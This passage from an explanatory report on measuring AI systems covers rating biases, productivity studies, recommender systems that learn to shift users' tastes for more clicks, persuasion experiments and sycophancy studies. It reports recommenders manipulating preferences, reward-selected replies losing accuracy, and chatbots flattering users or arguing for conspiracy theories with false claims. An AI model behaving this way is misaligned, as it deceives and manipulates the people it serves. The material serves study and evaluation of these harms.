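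Ratings also depend on customers' temperaments. Agents completed 38% of tasks for both anxious and skeptical simulated customers, but the conversation-only judge's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If a shop attracts more skeptical customers in December, its satisfaction score could fall while its service stays the same.

### Ratings that follow the description

People's expectations can affect their ratings even when they use the system themselves. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page describing a model from the same family, which could be the one they were about to use, a better one or a worse one. For instance, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was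 GPT-5.

Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after. GPT-5 scored the finished work without considering the descriptions.

Before using a model, participants who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read a deflated description rated it 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the work varied with the model's real capability, and the description had no statistically significant effect on quality.

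Morabito and colleagues also examined what predicted how much each person's opinion changed. The table shows the change in two opinion scores, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor.

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
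| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is distinguishable from zero, so a person could think less of the model despite producing good work, or more of it despite producing poor work.

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Quality was hard to score. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better, and this kind of noise makes any real relationship look weaker. On the picture task, the same image generator drew every picture, so better models had little room to produce better results. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it improved, so the strong link between the two isn't very informative.

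However, the scores were accurate enough to pick up differences between the models, and the descriptions were randomly assigned, which supports the finding that they affected first impressions. If a company announces an improved assistant and its ratings then rise, the announcement alone could therefore have raised them. Hiding the version's name during a comparison removes some of this effect, as long as users can't recognize the model from its replies.

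### Feeling faster

Productivity is a useful test of self-reports because researchers can check them against recorded times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

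| Time taken when the programmer could use AI | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Recorded time | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but felt as if it had taken 80. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

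The programmers could see whether their code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken the other way, because they did each task only once. The recorded times were also self-reported, but the programmers wrote them down task by task, which is much easier than comparing all their work in the study with an imagined alternative.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no change, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing the work AI helped with most.

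METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and some kind of AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares two models and doesn't show how either compares with working without AI, but it measures the script's running time, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

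AI now speeds up at least some of this work, but it is unclear whether people can tell by how much. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that they work three times as fast with AI as without it. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not worth much, such as a dashboard nobody needs.

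METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. They found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. But as of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people, its own trial of 16 programmers. The finding that people overestimate gains is credible, but the figure of about 40 percentage points shouldn't be applied to other workers or newer tools.

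Other research also finds that results depend on what researchers measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found more neutral and negative results among objective measures than among perceived ones. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it had saved them less than an hour. The engineers weren't necessarily mistaken, because they may have liked Copilot for reasons other than speed. In that case, a manager would be wrong to treat their satisfaction as a measure of time saved.

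### Better results that feel worse

People can also underrate what has helped them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known experiment in physics teaching at Harvard. Half the class listened to a polished lecture while the other half worked through the same material in small groups, and the halves swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the group work but felt that they had learned less.

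The researchers' explanation is that struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn, while a smooth explanation feels like understanding. An AI tutor chosen by student ratings might therefore explain everything well but set too few exercises. An audit that looks only for highly rated failures could also miss successes that people rated poorly. It should count these too, because a company loses them when it selects for satisfaction.

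*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder mismatch between perceived and measured productivity. In late 2024, programmers added a feature to a Java application with or without AI. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for those using AI, but the two groups felt about equally productive. Only habitual AI users felt clearly more productive with it. The researchers put people who preferred working with AI in the AI group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

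### When ratings track results

A trial by staff at the design-software company Figma comes closer to showing ratings and results changing together. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to an app's design, with or without Figma's AI tool. A moderator from an outside firm timed each task until the design matched a reference picture. The researchers asked people how easy each task was, but not how long they thought they had taken.

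| Effect of having the AI tool | Product managers | Product designers |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, for completed tasks | 35% less | 17% less |
| Average ease rating (1–7) | +1.42 | +0.07 |

The managers gained most by both measures. The two measures agreed less closely for designers, who finished the hardest task almost eight minutes sooner with the tool but didn't rate the task significantly easier. The times also leave out people who never finished, so they don't reflect that the tool helped many more managers finish the hardest task. Since Figma was testing its own product, an independent repeat would be useful.

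Unlike GAUGE's panel, the participants could compare their work with the target, and they found out within minutes whether it was right. They also had an easier question to answer than METR's programmers, because people can say how hard a task was without imagining how it would have gone otherwise. The better-informed judge in GAUGE had similar advantages, since it had access to the customer's goal and to what the agent had done about it.

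A user who can see one result may still be unable to judge another. A programmer's rating can be good evidence that the code runs but poor evidence that AI saved time. An airline customer who has opened the booking on the airline's website can reliably report that they have a seat, but not that it was the cheapest available.

A company auditing its ratings should therefore calculate the relative risk separately for each kind of task and each question it asks. Where satisfied conversations fail much less often than the rest, the company can use the ratings for routine monitoring and occasionally check a sample of records. Where the relative risk is close to 1, it needs to check the records themselves. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the judge, the simulated customers or the range of agents changes, and whenever the leading candidates are nearly equal. Companies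 should also repeat it after training a model on the ratings, because training can make failures more convincing.

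## Testing recommender systems for changed preferences

A company can check whether its assistant booked a seat by looking at the airline's records. It has no such independent record for a recommender system, because what the system produces is mostly the user's own reaction, such as a click, a like or another ten minutes of watching. If clicks go up after an update, the company can't tell from the total whether the recommender got better at finding things its users already enjoy or changed what they enjoy to something it can supply more easily.

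### Making users easier to please

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender influences people's opinions or tastes because this brings more engagement later. They built a small simulation to test whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to do this.

The recommender offers a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also gave the recommender one way to influence users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises, up to 75%, and right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same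 way. This crudely models a real finding that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan.

Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth (an invented figure). A recommender that shows this user only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. One that starts with seven right-wing posts gets less than one click from them, but they raise that chance to its limit. The other 23 posts then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

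The trained recommender learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on and the second quarter showing them mostly posts from the other side. In the second half, it showed posts that the user now agreed with more strongly. It used the same strategy on left- and right-wing users who weren't part of its training. Nothing in the simulation could polarize centrists, and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

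A much simpler recommender picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks, so a comparison of clicks would have missed the important difference between the two. A tester needs to look at the order of the posts and what happened to users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a stricter definition, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to in a world where its recommendations couldn't affect anyone's preferences. In a simulation, a tester can create that world by switching off the effect and retraining the recommender.

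None of this shows that a real platform polarizes its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into their simulation, and they chose an algorithm that is mathematically guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The larger systems that platforms use don't have that guarantee.

### Predicting how preferences will change

Nobody can switch off a recommender's influence on real people, and trying out a manipulative recommender on them would do the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Two years before inventing Bob and Diana, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate the influence before release, using records that a company already has:

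1. Collect the lists of items that earlier recommenders showed each user, and what the user chose from each list.
2. Train a model to infer the user's preferences from this history, and check that these preferences predict the next choice.
3. Let the model stand in for the user. The new recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, and the pick joins the history. Repeat this for as many steps as needed.
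4. Compare the preferences at each step with a reference, meaning the preferences the user would have had under some condition the tester trusts.

The comparison scores the same chosen items twice, according to how well they match each set of preferences:

difference = score by the preferences the recommender produced − score by the reference preferences

Recommendations can be scored by users' current preferences and by a reference set of preferences. If the first score is much higher, users like what they are getting mainly because their tastes have changed. Carroll and colleagues used two references: users' initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. To penalize unwanted changes, they trained a recommender on the sum of all three scores instead of the score from current preferences alone.

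They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These users choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, which makes those tastes easier to serve. They also drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. "Short-term" recommenders in the table optimize only for the next step, while "long-term" ones optimize for the total over the whole session.

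| Chosen items scored by | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the recommender produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty has the highest score in the first row, the only row that resembles what a platform normally measures. Its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by the tastes users started with. The penalty lowered the first-row score by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the score based on users' initial tastes to 6.21.

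The penalized recommender has the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained on that sum. The size of the sacrifice is more informative, because it shows roughly what a company would give up by exercising restraint, at least in this simulation. The first column shows that even a recommender that never plans ahead moved people away from their original tastes, although by less.

All of these figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a company would have to estimate. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same two long-term recommenders with their learned model, the penalized one still came out well ahead, by 14.87 to 8.91. But the unpenalized one scored 1.28 by users' initial preferences and 2.05 by the random reference, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. The model was good enough to choose between the two candidates, but a tester who used it to decide whether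 the unpenalized recommender was acceptable on its own would have mistaken two losses for small benefits.

The method also needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. If the assumption is wrong, the model predicts choices less well. A company can check those predictions but not the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that this may not be true of every real platform.

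### Choosing the reference

Neither reference is neutral. Using people's initial preferences treats every change as suspect, even a welcome one like Diana's. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a recommender that keeps people as they were.

Random recommendations are a way to account for changes in taste that would happen anyway. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything available, take it all in and decide for themselves. Nobody can collect that data, so random recommendations stand in for it. But a random selection reflects whatever people have uploaded. If most uploads on a video site are celebrity gossip, the "natural" preferences will be those of someone who has watched a great deal of it.

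Suppose a music service turns a pop fan into a jazz fan over the course of a year, and random songs would have left them with pop. The change will show up against both references. Neither comparison can show whether the service broadened this person's taste or just steered them towards music with cheaper licences, which depends partly on what the listener would say about it. Carroll and colleagues intend a large difference as a reason to investigate, not as a final judgment, and they accept that the method will penalize some harmless recommenders. Their decision to weight the three scores equally is also a judgment, and different weights would have produced a different recommender. A company should therefore choose its references and weights before it sees which candidate scores best under them, and publish the separate scores along with the total.

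### Rewarding predicted clicks

Another approach, from Everitt and colleagues, is to train a separate model to predict what the user would click on, and to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Changing the user's opinions then brings no extra reward, because the predictions stay the same.

In the example with the strong-left user, the model would still predict a 40% chance of a click on each left-wing post, however angry the real user had become. Showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing posts would earn 0.7 + 9.2 = 9.9 points, while showing only left-wing posts would earn 12. Starting with right-wing posts would therefore lose about two points, whereas it gained six clicks under the old reward.

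This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would do. A model trained on ordinary browsing sessions learns from people who had already read the earlier posts, so its predictions would include some of the influence they are supposed to leave out. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think this is the most promising solution they considered, but say it leaves a problem unsolved. Someone may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as an election or a new job. If the model never updates, the recommender will keep hiding political posts from a person who now wants them. But if the model updates from their clicks, it will again reflect the recommender's influence, because clicks don't show what caused the interest.

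The redesign also removes only the reward for changing people. A recommender could still change them as a side effect of showing posts they were always likely to click on. And it is still rewarded for the original user's clicks, so if that user couldn't resist misleading headlines, the recommender will continue to supply them.

### What Twitter amplified in 2023

Testing whether a feed shows people what they say they want is easier than testing whether it changes their preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023, before it became X, so the results describe that older system rather than X's current feed.

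The researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each person, without letting them see the page. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about bias, hostility and how they now felt about each side.

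| Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer than the newest-first feed did. But when asked, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the newest-first feed's. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets the algorithm showed them.

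The audit measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so it didn't test whether anyone's preferences changed. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on people's political hostility over periods of up to three months. Over the years, the algorithm also shapes the newest-first feed used as the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

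Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Most of this problem went away when the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets. The pool was also small, and half of it was chosen for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would be happy to read.

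### Feeds built from what people say they want

In three studies published in 2026, researchers tried to give people the feeds they asked for. The studies differed in when and how researchers asked people what they wanted, and this affected the answers.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them naturally. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources, but they hadn't reacted to those sources any more often. Twenty of them went on to build a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or an undecided voter. Compared with a feed ranked by total engagement, their feeds put more trustworthy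 sources near the top and had about as much political variety.

That is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to read, while Kim and colleagues asked them what somebody else ought to see. Many people would recommend balanced news to a stranger but skip much of it themselves. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who hadn't shown a gap between their coins and their reactions, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Two participants wanted a trustworthy feed but knew too little about the news sources to pick out the reliable ones, and they ended up with something close to the engagement ranking.

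In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 participants each wrote a description of a feed they would like. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss with a chatbot interviewer what the feed was for and what it should leave out, or to write a second description with written guidance. A language model used the descriptions to select posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. Written guidance alone made little difference.

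The interview also changed how people judged the posts. Everyone had written their first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds should have been about equally good in both groups. Yet people who had not been interviewed had about 1.36 times the odds of giving the posts in those feeds a higher rating. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting. The first feed may instead have looked worse next to a better one. In either case, the interview lowered ratings without making the feeds worse, and a company that tracked those ratings could conclude that helping people think about what they want was a mistake.

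Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, repeatedly asked people what they wanted to see while they were watching. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, occasionally asks whether a video fits, and suggests new preferences based on what they have been watching. It adds and hides videos to match, and it also watches and likes suitable videos in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend more of them. In a 10-day trial, 49.3% of the videos shown to the eight people with the full version matched their stated preferences, compared with 20.3% for seven people who had to open a separate page to change anything. The first group felt more in control. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 15 people only a large one would have been.

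People with the full version refined their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other group made one refinement in total. This suggests that a preference typed in once and never revisited is a poor record of what someone wants now. But 18 of the 80 preferences in the full version came directly from the feed, where the extension makes its suggestions. A system that helps people say what they want can also influence what they say. Barua and colleagues also had the extension like videos on users' behalf to help them, but anyone who later used the platform's record of those likes to study users' tastes would partly be studying the extension.

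### What a return visit means

Many platforms now consider *retention*, or whether people come back, as well as clicks, because people may click on a misleading headline but should eventually leave if they keep being disappointed.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, trains its recommender system to increase return visits. These visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for earlier signs of them. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week. About 4% of these people became regular users, and the team looked at what they did just before that. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs. Glancing at many different things was a bad sign, once the team accounted for how many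 images the person had seen.

Pinterest then changed its ranking to favor images that lead to saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. In a randomized test lasting several weeks, this raised weekly users by about 0.1%. Pinterest also penalized images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The overall results looked good at first, but a longer test showed that less frequent users were becoming less active. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the problem went away.

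The randomized tests show that the new rankings brought people back slightly more often, but not why. Someone may return to Pinterest because last week's recipe turned out well, which is a benefit. They may also return because they open the app whenever they're bored, or because they got a notification. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to the ranking of notifications, which raised weekly users by about 0.11%, and a notification can bring people back whether or not there is anything worth seeing. Another possibility is that people return because the site has given them a new taste that it is good at satisfying.

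Pinterest deliberately rewards the last of these. One of its changes doubles the weight of training examples in which a person engaged with something unlike their established interests, and this raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. A person who came for recipes and discovered woodworking may be delighted, or may just have one more reason to scroll. Wang and colleagues measured sessions, time, saves and active users, which would all rise in either case. They didn't report whether people cooked the recipes, built anything or felt their time was well spent.

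| Signal | What it is good for | How it can rise without a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and likes | Showing what appeals right now | Anger, curiosity, misleading headlines, changed tastes |
| Surveys while browsing | Showing what people say they want | Leading questions, suggestions, a good mood, changed tastes |
| Reflection days or weeks later | Showing whether people are glad of the time they spent | Poor memory, unhappy users who have left, changed tastes |
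| Return visits | Showing whether the appeal lasts | Habit, notifications, lack of alternatives, changed tastes |

Using several of these signals together helps with most of the problems in the last column. If return visits rise while people say their time was badly spent, habit is a likely explanation. But changed tastes appear in every row, because all four signals come from a person the recommender may already have influenced. Someone like Bob, who came to enjoy conspiracy theories, would look satisfied on all four. To detect the change, a tester needs to know what Bob wanted beforehand, or what happened to similar people who used a different recommender.

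## Measuring what persuasion and flattery do to beliefs

Researchers who study persuasion record what people believe before an AI has had a chance to influence them. A good persuasion experiment has four parts:

1. Ask people how strongly they hold a belief, let them talk to the AI, and ask again.
2. Randomly assign some people to a control group that has no such conversation, since answers can drift between two surveys for other reasons.
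3. Check the AI's claims against outside evidence.
4. Ask everyone again weeks later.

Suppose agreement with a statement rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the AI, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The conversation's effect is 8 points. If the two groups are 3 points apart a month later, a little over a third of the effect has lasted.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

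Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and had most of them talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one's accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. GPT-4o rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

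The researchers also built a reward model, which makes the experiments relevant to training on human reactions. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 with two open Llama models. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to 9.8, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

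Accuracy often fell where persuasion rose:

| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with and without the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models with and without training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 and from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
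| The larger Llama model with and without instructions to make things up | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

As the last row shows, telling a model to invent information made it less accurate and no more persuasive, which is evidence against the explanation that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. The reward model could therefore lower accuracy without favoring falsehoods, because it was trained on opinion change with no penalty for mistakes.

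A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect of about 9 points remained, so one short conversation still left people 3 or 4 points from where they would otherwise have been. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a related experiment in which a six-minute conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

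Hackenburg and colleagues could fact-check the claims but not the opinions people ended up with, since most political questions have no correct answer. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing 20 true claims and 5 false ones may have moved towards or away from the view they would hold if they knew everything relevant.

### Persuasion and approval

The reward model predicted opinion change, and none of these systems was trained on user approval. The experiments therefore don't show what would have happened if the reward model had predicted thumbs-up ratings instead.

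Part of the result probably carries over, because in both cases a model predicts how people will react, and that prediction determines which reply they get without requiring it to be true. Picking the best of 12 replies is also fairly weak optimization, and training that updates the chat model over many rounds can optimize further.

A system optimized for user approval may not change beliefs in the same direction as a persuader does. A persuader is rewarded for moving people away from their current opinion, whereas a system rewarded for a thumbs-up can often get one by agreeing. Its users might keep the same opinions and become more certain of them. To detect this, testers need to ask people how sure they are, as well as which side they are on.

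### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how this kind of agreement affects people in personal disputes. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* added a third, for a total of 2,405. The researchers registered their plans for all three in advance.

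In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had posted a dispute on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose four disputes in which readers had voted against the poster. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the vote. In the third experiment, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

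Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these ratings compared with a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
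| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence.

These are measurements of beliefs and intentions straight after a conversation. The researchers came closest to measuring behaviour when they analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether people apologized in their real disputes, or whether any relationship got better or worse. More apologies wouldn't always be an improvement, since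 some people apologize too readily to someone who treats them badly.

The comparison also has no neutral condition, so the one-point gap in the live chat could mean that agreement made people more sure of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as mild approval. The problem matters most for the real disputes, because nobody had established who was right. The critical version of GPT-4o condemned every user, including some who had presumably done nothing wrong.

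### A crowd's verdict as the standard

The imagined disputes could at least be compared with an outside opinion. The Decoder describes one post from the study in which the writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit commenter explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

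Most people would agree with the Reddit users in that case. A crowd has no stake in the dispute, which gives it an advantage over the person asking. But it has heard only one side and may not share the values of the people involved. The preprint also takes the top comment as the crowd's verdict, which can hide a close vote. Cheng and colleagues found similar results with judgments from paid online workers, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the views of Reddit users.

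The choice of disputes matters too. Across 2,000 posts in which Reddit had ruled against the poster, 11 AI models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average, about as often as a coin toss would. To show bias in the user's favor, a tester needs disputes that went both ways, and has to find that the models wrongly clear people more often than they wrongly blame them. Cheng and colleagues also report more convincing evidence from ordinary requests for advice, where the models endorsed what the user had done much more often than human advisers did.

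A tester who uses crowd verdicts should therefore describe the result as disagreement with a crowd, keep the vote counts, and rely mainly on cases that were nearly unanimous. It also helps to separate moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to leave rubbish on a tree, from facts that can be checked, such as the park's rules.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI for comparison. They made it by having a second model remove any affirming language from the first model's replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with an AI. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person any more than those who used the neutral AI, and considered the other person's perspective just as much.

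This only partly tests Cheng and colleagues' finding, because they asked people about their own conduct rather than the other person's. But it suggests that some of the earlier gap came from criticism lowering people's confidence. Alternatively, even a carefully neutral reply may reassure people, in which case the neutral AI had some of the same effect as the sycophantic one.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after each conversation, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were no more certain of their views and no less humble about their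 possible mistakes.

The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against the neutral group's 5.70, although both groups spent about as much time with others. Researchers who asked only about the chatbot would have found only an improvement. Under the first section's formula, the most likely explanation is that the group's standard rose. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for part of the drop. The drop was small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

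Letting people choose between AIs may not help. When 500 people tried all three kinds without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

An AI that changes people's minds can also leave them better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months, which is unusually durable by the standard of Hackenburg and colleagues.

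DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a similar method with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy. ChatGPT had three turns to persuade them of the view that academic economists share. DiGiuseppe and Robison told it to be as persuasive as possible but not to fabricate evidence or deceive. They mainly measured whether people moved towards the economists' answer, which gave the study a standard of correctness that a survey of political opinions lacks.

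AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three experiments.

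| AI | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, arguing for the truth changed beliefs no more on average than arguing for a falsehood, although it produced more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people when the AI argued against the theory and for 7% when it argued in favor. Instructing the AI to be accurate barely reduced its effect when it argued against the theory, but removed about two-thirds of its effect when it argued in favor, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it.

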